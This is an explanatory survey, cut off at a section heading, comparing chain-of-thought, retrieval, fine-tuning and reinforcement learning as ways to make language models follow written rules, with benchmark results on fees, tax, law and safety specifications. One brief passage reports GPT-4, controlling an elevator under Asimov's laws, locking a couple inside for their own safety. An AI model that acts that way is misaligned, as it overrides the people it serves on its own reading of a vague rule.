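# Chain-of-thought, retrieval, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to make language models follow written rules

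## What it takes for a language model to follow a written rule

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token, or small piece, at a time by estimating which token is likely to come next. What it writes depends on its weights and its prompt. The weights are numbers that set how strongly the units of the model's network connect to one another. During training, an algorithm adjusts those connections when the model makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write, and changing it requires no further training, unlike changing the weights.

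Businesses and public bodies use language models for work governed by written rules, such as quoting baggage fees, calculating tax or deciding which requests to refuse. Errors can be expensive. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Canadian airline that had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave incorrect guidance. A model's specification is the full text of the rules it should follow. Developers can put that text in the prompt and have the model reason about it, use a search system to supply the relevant passage, train the model on examples of the rules in use, or reward it for complying.

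### Short constraints, policies and long specifications

The easiest rules to state are one-line constraints on the form of an answer. IFEval, a widely used test from 2023, has 541 prompts with one to three such constraints each, according to *LIFT* (2026). *SEIF* (2026) lists typical examples, such as a minimum of 400 words or a keyword that must appear exactly three times. A short script can check these constraints, and they apply whatever the answer is about. But success on familiar constraints doesn't reliably predict success on new ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) tested models on unseen constraint types and showed that most had overfitted to a small set, meaning that they had learned those constraints better than the general skill.

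A policy with exceptions is harder to follow, because what it requires depends on the case. In *τ-bench* (2024), a simulation of customer service, the airline's policy covers bag allowances, flight changes and combinations of payment methods, and some of its limits vary with the customer's membership tier and cabin class. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Instruction Following* that an agent can carry out an instruction without understanding the background to it, but has to judge whether a rule applies, because rules are abstract and conditional. To apply a rule about "members", for example, the agent has to work out whether the customer is one.

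Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Does In-Context Learning Fall Short and Why?*, call a task "specification-heavy" when its rules are so long or intricate that a person needs hours of study to master them. US federal tax is a fair example. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems on tax, airline baggage, immigration appeals and housing law. In the problems that ask for a tax bill, the statute averages 6,118 tokens and the description of the taxpayer's circumstances averages 83. Much of the statute will have no bearing on the particular taxpayer.

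### Five steps from rule to answer

Lawyers have a standard way of dividing up this work: identify the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts, and reach a conclusion. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LegalBench*, used that scheme to organise 162 legal tasks for language models. They illustrate it with a company that sells mostly in Texas, has a factory in Florida and keeps its headquarters in California. The issue is where its principal place of business lies. The rule, from a Supreme Court case, points to the place where the senior officers direct the company. The chief executive and board work in California, so the answer is California. Guha and colleagues treat interpretation of legal text as a separate skill, and for language models it helps to separate it too, along with one more step at the end:

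1. Find the rule. This includes exceptions, and any rule about how other rules combine.
2. Interpret it, that is, settle what its words mean.
3. Match the facts to it.
4. Compute the result, or take the right branch where the rule says "if".
5. Comply in the output, so that what the model finally writes or does agrees with what it worked out.

An invented airline checks a member's first bag for free and charges anyone else $40 for it. A second bag costs $50. A bag over 50 lb adds $100 and a bag over 62 inches (length plus width plus height) adds $150, but if both surcharges apply to a bag, the airline charges only the higher one. A member arrives with an ordinary first bag and a second that weighs 55 lb and measures 65 inches. The member owes $0 + $50 + $150 = $200.

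If a model answers $300, it has added both surcharges (0 + 50 + 100 + 150) and failed to find the rule that only the higher one applies. Zhou and colleagues found the same error with real rules from American Airlines. For a 98 lb bag measuring 64 inches, a model added a $30 oversize fee to a $200 overweight fee and charged $230, but the policy allowed only $200. They classify this as a failure to recall a rule and found that the rules models most often overlooked were mainly those that apply only under particular conditions.

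An answer of $240 indicates a failure at a different step, matching the facts. The sum is 40 + 50 + 150, so the model has the right fee schedule and handles the surcharges correctly, but it has charged a member as a non-member.

Some wrong answers are harder to diagnose because different errors can produce the same total. A model that reads "62 inches" as a limit on the longest side will decide that the bag is not oversize and charge 0 + 50 + 100 = $150, which is a failure of interpretation. A model that reads the policy correctly but picks the lower surcharge also arrives at $150, by taking the wrong branch. A model can also work out the correct $200 and still fail at the last step, for instance by checking in the bag without collecting the fee. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) notes that τ-bench gives an agent zero if it breaks any part of the policy, even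 if the customer got what they asked for.

Which step fails depends heavily on the kind of rule. Dou and colleagues examined the hard problems that three OpenAI models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2) got wrong on every attempt. The models had to translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a separate program then ran the result. In housing law, with worked examples in the prompt, 96.8% of the failures came from the wrong rule. In tax calculations without examples, 52% came from wrong facts under the right rule, such as a mistaken filing status. In baggage problems with examples, every failure was numerical. These percentages cover only the most stubborn cases, so they are weak evidence of how often each error occurs in ordinary use. The study also counts misreadings of a rule as "wrong rule", so its figures don't separate errors of interpretation from errors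 in choosing the rule.

Sometimes a written rule has no single correct reading. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model told to "minimize harm" might count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well, and might switch between the two. In one of the paper's dialogues, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, controlled an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When told of a lockdown during a deadly epidemic, it shut a couple inside for their own safety. Later it let them out under the same laws, reasoning that keeping them there risked more harm than good.

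Nested conditions can make even explicit rules hard for a model to follow. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated artificial company policies and varied how deeply the "if" conditions were nested. With the policy in the prompt and twelve types of task to handle, Alibaba's open model Qwen-3-32B succeeded 71% of the time at a depth of one and 11% at a depth of three.

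Small error rates also compound. If an answer needs ten rule applications and each is 95% reliable, independently of the rest, the whole answer is right only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). The 2024 results of Zhou and colleagues fit this pattern. On their easiest airline problems, o1-preview, an early OpenAI model built for reasoning, applied 89% of the rules it needed and applied them correctly 97% of the time, yet got only 54% of the totals right. Those scores are now out of date. On a hard subset of the same problems, Dou and colleagues measured 91% for the later o3 when it had worked examples and wrote its solution as a Prolog program. Errors still compound in any model that is less than perfectly reliable, and the effect is greatest with long specifications.

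### Where each method keeps the rule

The methods differ in where they keep the rule, and that largely determines what it costs to change one.

Prompting means putting the rule in the prompt. The model works from the instructions, and perhaps a few examples, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Every request has to include the rules, which adds to the text the model must process. Company policies in prompts can reach about 50,000 tokens, according to Liu and colleagues, and sometimes exceed what a model can accept.

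Chain-of-thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. It lets the model list the fees before adding them up, and leaves the rule where it was. Developers first got it by asking for it in the prompt. Reasoning models write a long chain-of-thought by default because their developers trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning. The extra text makes each answer take more time and computing. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write that chain-of-thought prompting acts only at answer time and gives unstable results, so they train the reasoning into the weights.

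Retrieval augmentation keeps the rules in an outside store, searches it for passages relevant to the case, and adds them to the prompt. In the system that *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes, a language model first breaks a document into small rules, each with one condition and one action. When a case arrives, a model judges which conditions it meets, and the system passes on only the matching rules. This keeps the prompt short, but the answer now depends on finding the right rules. If the search returns the two surcharges but misses the sentence about charging only the higher, even a model that reasons flawlessly will answer $300. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested finding and applying rules together on a store of 4.94 million invented rules. They concluded that abstract rules are hard to retrieve because their wording only weakly resembles that of the questions.

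Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moves the rule into the weights by way of examples. Each example pairs an input x with a desired output y, and training reduces the quantity

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the t-th token of the desired output, given the input and the tokens before it. The sum shrinks as the model finds the whole desired output more probable. If the output includes a chain-of-thought, the model learns to produce the reasoning as well as the answer. Nothing in the formula mentions a rule. The model has to pick the rule up from cases, so an exception that appears in few examples may leave little trace.

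Continued pretraining also changes the weights, by training the model to predict the next word in plain text about the rules. Liu and colleagues aimed for internalisation, which means training a model to follow a policy without the policy's text in the prompt. To do this, they generated paraphrases of the policy, questions and answers about it, and simulated scenarios that depend on its harder conditions.

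Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the rule to define the reward. A verifier scores the model's attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a common variant, compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same prompt. For baggage fees, the verifier can be a few lines of code that calculate the correct total. For a rule about tact, it probably has to be another model, which must interpret the rule. Training enforces only what the verifier checks, and afterward the reward is no longer present, so the model relies on what it learned in its weights.

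The invented policy illustrates what a rule change requires. Suppose the airline raises the oversize surcharge from $150 to $175, so the same member now owes $225.

| Method | Where the rule sits | What the airline has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | In the prompt | Edit one number |
| Chain-of-thought | In the prompt, with written working after it | Edit that number, and correct any worked example in the prompt |
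| Retrieval augmentation | In an outside store | Edit the stored rule and any duplicates |
| SFT | In the weights, learned from examples | Recalculate every example that charges the oversize surcharge, then train again |
| Continued pretraining | In the weights, learned from text about the rules | Rewrite every passage that gives the old fee, then train again |
| RL | In the reward during training, in the weights afterwards | Edit one number in the verifier, then train again |

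Retraining also requires new tests, because it can disturb behaviour that was already correct. Rules kept outside the model avoid this problem, and people can inspect them. *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) weighs the benefit of inspectable rules against the limit that they help only as far as the model can read and apply them.

Real systems combine the methods. The internalised models of Liu and colleagues receive a short identifier in place of the policy, and a routing or retrieval system would supply that identifier in deployment. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) combines continued pretraining with RL and includes the policy's text only during training. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic that He and colleagues describe, a model criticises and revises its own answers using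 written principles. The revisions are used for fine-tuning, and the model's judgements between pairs of answers are then used for RL. *BabelSafe* (2026) presents a safety classifier that is trained on its rules and still reads them at answer time. After a policy update, its F1 (a score from 0 to 100 that balances finding all the violations against raising false alarms) was 97 on basic user queries under both the old rules and the new. When a combination like this succeeds, a controlled comparison is needed to tell which method was responsible.

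Researchers disagree on four questions. The first is whether training can replace the text of the rules. Liu and colleagues cut prompts by up to 97.3%, while the *BabelSafe* classifier is still given the rules so that it depends less on memory. The second is what RL adds to SFT, since Dou and colleagues found gains only in some domains and with some styles of prompt. The third is which method makes models follow safety rules, which are often ambiguous and which some users try to get around. The fourth is how far benchmark scores can be trusted. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine rule-following benchmarks and found faults that can cause an answer to lose marks for following the rules.

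## The case for reasoning over the rules in the prompt

The most direct way to apply a specification is to put all of it in the prompt and have the model reason through it before answering. The model works from the exact wording, edits take effect with the next request, and nobody has to check whether the weights still encode an old rule. The model can also quote the clause it relied on, so a customer or auditor can look it up. Reasoning in written steps also suits rules with many parts, because the model can apply one clause at a time and use the results of earlier steps.

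The case for reasoning over rules in the prompt gets stronger the more often the rules change. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that specifications differ between applications and keep evolving, so retraining a model for each version is expensive. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that fine-tuning risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

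Models can also sometimes follow rules that were not in their training data. For CL-bench, experts wrote 500 long texts from material they had invented, altered or taken from obscure sources. In one kind of task, the model reads about the legal system of a fictional country and decides cases under it. When the researchers withheld the texts, the share of tasks solved fell below 1%. With the texts, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks on laws and regulations, so the text in the prompt must account for nearly all of its success.

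### Fees, trades and taxes in RuleArena

RuleArena, a benchmark from Zhou and colleagues, tests this approach in its simplest form. Each prompt contains the rules for one domain, up to about 20,000 tokens, and an instruction to reason step by step. The benchmark covers 10 rules on American Airlines fees, 54 on player transactions in the National Basketball Association (NBA) and 31 on US income tax. Its 816 problems have three levels of difficulty, and the harder ones involve more bags, more teams and deals, or more tax forms. Scripts that encode the rules calculate the correct answers for fees and tax. People who know the NBA's rules wrote the NBA problems and listed the rules that each one requires.

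Suppose R is the set of rules that a problem needs and U is the set that the model used. The two measures of whether it chose the right rules are

recall = |R ∩ U| / |R| and precision = |R ∩ U| / |U|.

Recall falls when the model misses a rule, and precision falls when it uses an irrelevant one. Application correctness is the share of the rules in U that the model applied without error, and accuracy measures whether the final answer was right. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, inferred from each response which rules the model had used, so every measure except accuracy is approximate.

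All the models date from 2024. Without a worked example in the prompt, three of them solved these percentages of the problems at levels one, two and three:

| Model | Airline fees | NBA transactions | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 26 / 24 | 42 / 7 / 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 0 / 1 | 38 / 40 / 28 | 32 / 2 / 0 |
| o1-preview | 54 / 37 / 21 | 44 / 47 / 24 | 72 / 28 / 19 |

These scores were first published before the audit by Xiao and Cai and are out of date, but the pattern across domains is still informative. o1-preview, the only reasoning model of the three, was far ahead on fees and tax but had no clear lead on NBA transactions. The comparison is loose because o1-preview differs from the other two models in more than its reasoning. Every model in the main experiments also wrote out its steps, so those experiments include no scores for direct answers.

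The difference between domains probably comes from how easy the rules are to tell apart. Fee and tax rules are distinct, and no model used an irrelevant one. The hard part was completing a long chain of steps, and extra reasoning should help with that. Many NBA rules, by contrast, have near-duplicates. In one problem, a team's payroll of $140 million put it below the league's salary cap, but the model chose an exception meant for teams above the cap. That exception allowed a first-year salary of about $12.8 million, while the correct one allowed about $8.0 million. Even on the easiest trades, o1-preview found only half the rules it needed, and about a quarter of the rules it used were irrelevant.

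Recall was more closely related to accuracy than the other measures were, and the relation was almost linear. One worked example in the prompt raised recall sharply. With it, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, found 92% of the rules on the easiest fee problems, up from 60%, and got 32% of answers right, up from 3%. On the hardest fee problems it still got only 4% right. The rules that models applied least reliably were mostly those that combine several earlier results. Models also made simple arithmetic errors, and in one tax problem 24% of $146,144 was calculated as $35,094.56, which is $20 too much. Zhou and colleagues also found that adding irrelevant rules to the prompt lowered accuracy significantly, which is a drawback of supplying a whole specification when a case needs only part of it.

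### SpecBench and the Align3 procedure

A cleaner test runs the same model with its reasoning switched off and on. Zhang and colleagues did this with SpecBench, a benchmark of 1,500 prompts in five settings that include children's stories, travel planning and biochemistry. Each setting has about 20 rules, roughly half on safety and half on helpful behaviour, and the prompt always includes them. Two-thirds of the prompts invite an unsafe answer, often in disguise. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, judges whether the answer meets each rule, and the answer then scores

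(1 − v) × (0.3 + 0.7b),

where v is 1 if the answer breaks any safety rule and 0 if it breaks none, and b is the share of the relevant behavioural rules that it meets. A safe answer that meets eight out of ten behavioural rules scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. An unsafe answer scores zero, however helpful it is.

On SpecBench, reasoning raised the average score of each of Alibaba's six Qwen3 models by between 1.5 and 7.7 points out of 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 12.7 points. SpecBench's rules require judgement more than calculation, so the benefit of reasoning isn't limited to arithmetic.

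Zhang and colleagues then designed Align3, which controls when the model considers each set of rules. The model first reasons about the behavioural rules and aims for the most helpful answer. When it writes the marker that would end its reasoning, the system adds the safety rules and has the model revise its plan. Just before the answer, the system presents all the rules for a final check. The table compares Align3 with other ways to use extra computing on Qwen3-14B.

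| Method | Safety | Behaviour | Combined score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 64.3 | 70.6 | 51.0 | 946 |
| Self-Refine (15 rounds of self-criticism, reasoning mode off) | 67.2 | 77.6 | 58.0 | 37,626 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 70.0 | 73.8 | 57.3 | 1,550 |
| MoreThink (three rounds of reasoning) | 70.1 | 73.5 | 57.3 | 1,837 |
| Align3 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 62.9 | 1,832 |

MoreThink provides a rough test of what Align3's staged return to the rules contributes, because it keeps the three rounds of reasoning but drops that return. It used almost the same number of tokens as Align3 and scored no better than ordinary reasoning. On this evidence, making a model think for longer helps little by itself, and Align3's gain comes from directing the model back to the rules. Most of that gain was in safety.

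Other results in the same study show how much depends on training. GPT-5-chat scored highest, at 82.1, although the researchers classed it among the models without a reasoning mode. They attributed its success largely to OpenAI's safety training. DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek's R1 model, scored 35.0, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 44.5. Align3 raised the DeepSeek version's score to 42.8, still below Meta's, so reasoning over the rules can improve a model considerably without making up for shortcomings in its training.

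### Longer and less familiar rules

SpecBench's lists of 20 rules are short. CL-bench has 566 tasks on whole rule systems, such as new games, invented programming languages and technical standards, and their prompts average about 12,200 tokens. Dou and colleagues ran ten leading models of 2025 on CL-bench, all in reasoning mode. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the rule-system tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 19.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 13.8%.

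These figures make the models' work look worse than it is, because an answer to a rule-system task has to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 14.6 items. A model that satisfied each item 91% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. A low score is therefore compatible with mostly correct work, though that is little help to a user who needs the whole answer to be right.

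More reasoning helped only slightly. Across all of CL-bench, GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of tasks at its low reasoning setting and 23.7% at its high one. On several types of task, GPT-5.2 did no better or did worse with more reasoning. When GPT-5.1 failed at the high setting, it had ignored something in the text in 55% of cases and misapplied something in 62%, and some failures involved both. The better models ignored less of the text, but all ten models misapplied it at similar rates.

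*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined on CL-bench to the task or its text, most of them to explicit statements. In the same study, twelve methods for getting more out of the text brought limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt, even though plain prompting has clear weaknesses on this benchmark.

The errors are easier to see when the rules are shorter and the chain of steps is known. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes simple if-then rules from sources such as government reports, contracts and how-to guides, and adds conditions, negations, exceptions and priorities. Each of its 96 problems gives the model 200 rules and a scenario that needs five of them. The researchers tested 11 models from 2026 with reasoning modes turned off where possible, so the results show the errors that extended reasoning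 would have to correct.

GPT-5.5 had the best average score on problems whose rules came from one source, 53.8 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best on problems that mixed sources, 50.3. Mean scores fell sharply as chains of dependent steps got longer, from 68.1 for two steps to 40.0 for three and 31.2 for four. Exceptions caused more trouble than any other kind of addition to a rule. Cutting the list to the five relevant rules helped, but it only raised MiniMax-M2.7's score from 25.4 to 40.5.

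RuleWeaver also shows that models can cite the right rules and still misapply them. The models usually cited rules in the required format and rarely brought in outside facts. But among the answers that cited all five of the right rules, 66% misapplied a rule they had cited, and 75% failed to carry conclusions properly from one step to the next. An auditor can use the citations to find which clauses to read, but still has to check how the model applied them.

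The strongest models of late 2026 have not closed the gap. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 11 models on 240 problems in which both the rules and the facts of the case are scattered across files. The models worked as agents that could search the files and run code. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest average score, 55.3%. It scored 85.9% on tax but only 26.9% on procurement and 25.5% on PostgreSQL, a database system.

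Yuan and colleagues also tested the problems with a verified list of the necessary rules and the links between them. This raised GPT-6.1-Sol's average to 60.4% but didn't change its score on PostgreSQL, so its difficulty there must have been in applying the rules rather than finding them. The number of rules can't explain the strong results on tax, since tax problems involve about 12 rules on average and procurement problems about 9. Models may have seen far more worked tax calculations in training. If so, good results on tax are a poor guide to how a model will handle a company's private rulebook.

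### Experiments in which reasoning lowered compliance

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that reasoning can also make models worse at following instructions. They tested 15 models, mostly from 2024, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They used IFEval, which has one-line constraints on form, and ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions that chain, nest or choose between several constraints. By their count, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when they reasoned, and all of them did worse on ComplexBench. On IFEval, Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%. Most of the losses on ComplexBench were smaller, though Llama 3.2 1B lost 10 points.

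The harm was much smaller in models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 points on IFEval and 0.8 on ComplexBench when it used its built-in thinking mode. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning, by 1.9 points on IFEval and 0.1 on ComplexBench. The large losses came from telling ordinary models to think step by step, which few developers would need to do today.

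Li and colleagues offer attention as a partial explanation, at most, for the harm. Attention is the weight a language model gives each earlier token when it produces a new one, which determines how much the earlier token influences the result. They measured the attention on the words of the constraint while the model wrote its answer, and found that it was lower when the model had reasoned first. The link between this drop and the harm is a correlation. They also read the cases by hand. Some models planned the content carefully but overran a word limit, and others added a helpful English explanation to an answer that was supposed to be entirely in another language. In other cases reasoning helped, for instance with producing valid JSON, a structured data format, or with using a rare letter a set number of times.

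In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 open reasoning models on MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems with one to three added constraints, such as avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in only 50.7% of its answers. Compliance was lower where the chain-of-thought was longer. That could reflect harder problems, which call for more reasoning, so Fu and colleagues also lengthened the reasoning artificially by adding the word "Wait" whenever a small DeepSeek model was about to stop. Compliance declined steadily as they raised the number of additions from two to eight.

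Longer reasoning in training had a similar effect. Fu and colleagues trained the same small model further with RL that rewarded only correct mathematics, and varied the maximum length of its responses.

| Maximum response length in training | Answers that met all constraints (%) | Mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.3 |
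| 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 39.8 |

The changes in compliance are small and not perfectly regular, but compliance was best with the shortest limit, which also gave the worst mathematics results, and worst with the longest limit. The reward did not depend on whether the model followed the constraints, so the experiment provides little evidence about RL that rewards a model for following them.

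To remedy this, Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met all its constraints in 59.3% of answers, up from 43.8%, but its mathematics score on the same problems dropped from 70.0% to 63.8%. Align3 also brings the rules back just before the answer, and in SpecBench both safety and behaviour improved. The results probably differ because the rules in SpecBench define the task. A ban on commas has nothing to do with solving an equation, so the model has to divide its effort between the two.

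Li and colleagues tried four remedies: adding corrected examples to the prompt, having the model review its draft, letting the model decide whether to reason, and training a separate classifier to make that decision. Adding examples sharply lowered the smaller Llama models' scores. Review worked well for stronger models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's IFEval score from 79.5% to 87.6%, slightly above its score without reasoning. The classifier was the most dependable remedy, but it often raised scores little above what the models achieved without reasoning. With it, Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.8% on ComplexBench, compared with 60.2% when it always reasoned and 66.8% when it never did.

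### Which rules gain from reasoning and which lose

Both of the 2025 studies rely heavily on constraints on the form of an answer. Reasoning might therefore hurt only with such constraints and still help with rules that determine an answer's content. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It compares five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off, using the same weights and prompts. Thinking lowered the overall scores by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of the prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

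Thinking raised scores by 5.3 points on constraints that require counting or coordination across the whole answer, but lowered them by 8.5 points on constraints on exact local form, where one stray comma means failure. Senthil Kumar drew up these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in those models is partly a product of the sorting. A better test was to apply the same groups to four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, where the first group gained between 10.6 and 20.1 points and the second lost between 5.3 and 9.6. None of the Hunyuan models did worse overall with thinking on, which contradicts any general claim that reasoning damages compliance.

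The study also casts doubt on attention as the main explanation. Thinking made some of the final answers much longer, and a longer answer has more places for a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss on exact form shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. That comparison excludes the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it probably understates the harm, but length clearly matters. A separate model rated how closely each chain-of-thought dealt with the constraint. For counting and coordination, the ratings were highest in the cases that passed without thinking and failed with it, so those answers broke constraints that the reasoning had discussed.

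Of the five steps from rule to answer, reasoning seems to help with matching the facts and computing the result, but to make the last step, writing an output that complies, worse. Errors of form are also the easiest to catch, since a short script can find a forbidden comma and trigger another attempt. A wrong filing status or a missed exception is much harder to detect. For a specification-heavy task, a developer should usually accept some extra errors of form in return for better application of the rules.

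Reasoning doesn't always help with complex instructions, though. ComplexBench contains nested and conditional instructions, and every model that Li and colleagues tested on it did worse with step-by-step prompting. However, many of its constraints concern the wording or format of the answer, and the models were mostly weaker ones. Gains on realistic tasks can also be modest. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted violations of instructions in business question-answering and found 1,202 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking and 1,094 with it, a fall of 9%. GPT-5, a reasoning model, had the fewest at 660, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 also did well without reasoning.

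*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (November 2026) suggests that the direction of the effect can depend on the model. It tested translation prompts that give a word a meaning that conflicts with what the model already knows. In one version, the prompt tells the model to ignore the supplied meaning. GPT-5.5 used the word's ordinary meaning in 67.7% of those trials without reasoning and in 97.0% with it, and it still used the supplied meaning almost every time in the other versions. Two Qwen3 models reacted in the opposite way. With thinking on, they used the supplied meaning in about 99% of all trials, so they must have used it in the great majority of those that told them to ignore it. Reasoning made GPT-5.5 more likely to recognize when a rule did not apply, but it made the Qwen3 models less likely to set the rule aside, which would be a serious fault with any specification that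 contains exceptions.

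## The case for retrieving the relevant rules

Some specifications are too long for any prompt. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, gathered the statutes of about 50 US states and territories. Each jurisdiction's statutes filled between 10,676 and 155,974 passages, or very roughly 4 million to 54 million tokens. Most of the researchers' questions about housing law depended on only one or two of those passages, so retrieval augmentation can leave the rest out of the prompt.

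### From rule book to prompt

El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations*, describe a simple system for the international rules on radio frequencies. It works in five steps:

1. Split the regulations into passages of a few hundred words.
2. Index the passages. An embedding model turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
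3. Search with the case. The same model turns the question into a vector q, and the system ranks every passage vector d by its similarity to q. A common measure is the cosine, (q · d) / (|q| |d|).
4. Add the best matches to the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them.
5. Have the language model answer.

Many systems instead search with BM25, an older method that looks for words the question and the passage share and gives more weight to rare words.

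Passage length matters because a short passage can contain a rule without its conditions. When the radio system retrieved seven passages of 700 words each, it found text that sufficiently overlapped the source of the answer for about 97% of questions. Passages of 150 or 300 words did clearly worse, and so did searches that returned only three passages. When a new edition of the regulations appears, the operator indexes it without changing the model.

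### Fewer rules to confuse

A shorter prompt also contains fewer rules that the model could apply by mistake. Sun and colleagues measured this in 2024 with a benchmark called RuleBench. They didn't run a search system. Instead, they gave models no rule, the correct rule alone, or the correct rule mixed with 2 or 30 others from the same task. The correct rule alone is what a perfect search would return, and the mixture with 30 others stands in for a whole rule book. One task was to sort harmful texts into six categories, with these percentages correct:

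| Model | No rule | Correct rule only | With 2 others | With 30 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.3 | 98.6 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.7 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 80.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.1 | 99.7 | 88.9 | 72.6 |

The scores with the correct rule are inflated because ChatGPT wrote each rule from the text and its correct category, so the rule nearly reveals the answer. The effect of the other rules is more informative, and it was small for GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models. Rules that resemble one another did more harm. In a task about family relationships, where each rule is a chain such as "A has a son B, B has an uncle C", two extra rules cut GPT-4o's score from 81.2% to 65.5%.

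Chain-of-thought mostly did not help on RuleBench. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models reasoned straight from question to answer, when they needed to try each rule in turn and decide whether it applied. None of the models tested was a reasoning model, so the finding may not hold today.

Sun and colleagues also used SFT to train Llama 2 7B to pick out the right rule from prompts that mixed it with random others. Training on artificial puzzles about strings of letters raised scores by only about 3 to 4 points on family relationships, harmful texts and criminal charges. Training on examples from the tasks themselves helped far more. With two extra rules in the prompt, it raised the family-relationship score from 40.4% to 89.5%. This suggests that the skill of choosing a rule transfers only weakly between domains, although training on the task examples may also have taught the model something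 about families.

### Search compared with a long prompt

RuleBench's 30 short rules are a mild test. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench to a fictional bank with 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in all. Some models can fit the whole collection in the prompt, so the researchers could directly compare a long prompt with search. The 97 tasks need 18.6 documents each on average, and the agent has to leave the bank's database in exactly the right state. Some of the software tools it needs appear only in the documents.

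The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, along with the radio system's results on multiple-choice questions.

| Rules and model | No documents | Everything in the prompt | Best search | Only the necessary documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, GPT-5.2 | about 2 | about 12 | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| Bank, Gemini 3 Pro | about 2 | about 12 | 15.7 | 33.3 |
| Radio, GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.6 | 70.9 | not tested |

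(The figure of 2% is an average over all the models that Shi and colleagues tested.)

The most informative comparison is between a prompt with all the documents and one with only the necessary documents. Both contain every document the task requires, so the other 680 or so must have lowered each model's score by about 20 points. This is much stronger evidence of distraction than RuleBench provides, and it comes from far more capable models.

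The benefit of search is less consistent. It doubled GPT-5.2's score but raised Gemini 3 Pro's by only about 4 points. One reason is that the agents write their own queries, some better than others. With the same embedding search, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the necessary documents, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off found 28%. Every model that used reasoning did best with a command line, which let the agent look through the documents as files, but this added a median of 6.6 seconds to each turn compared with embedding search.

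The radio result overstates the benefit of retrieval because its questions were easier to match to a passage than real cases usually are to a rule. A language model wrote each question from a single passage, so one passage was always enough to answer it, and the question probably echoed the passage's wording.

Search also greatly reduces how much text the model has to read. Each embedding search of the bank's documents returns ten documents, or about 2,800 tokens, and agents made about ten searches per task. Even if no document came up twice, those searches would return only about a seventh of the full collection. For a company policy of a few thousand tokens, the saving would hardly justify the risk of missing a clause.

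### How often search finds the right statute

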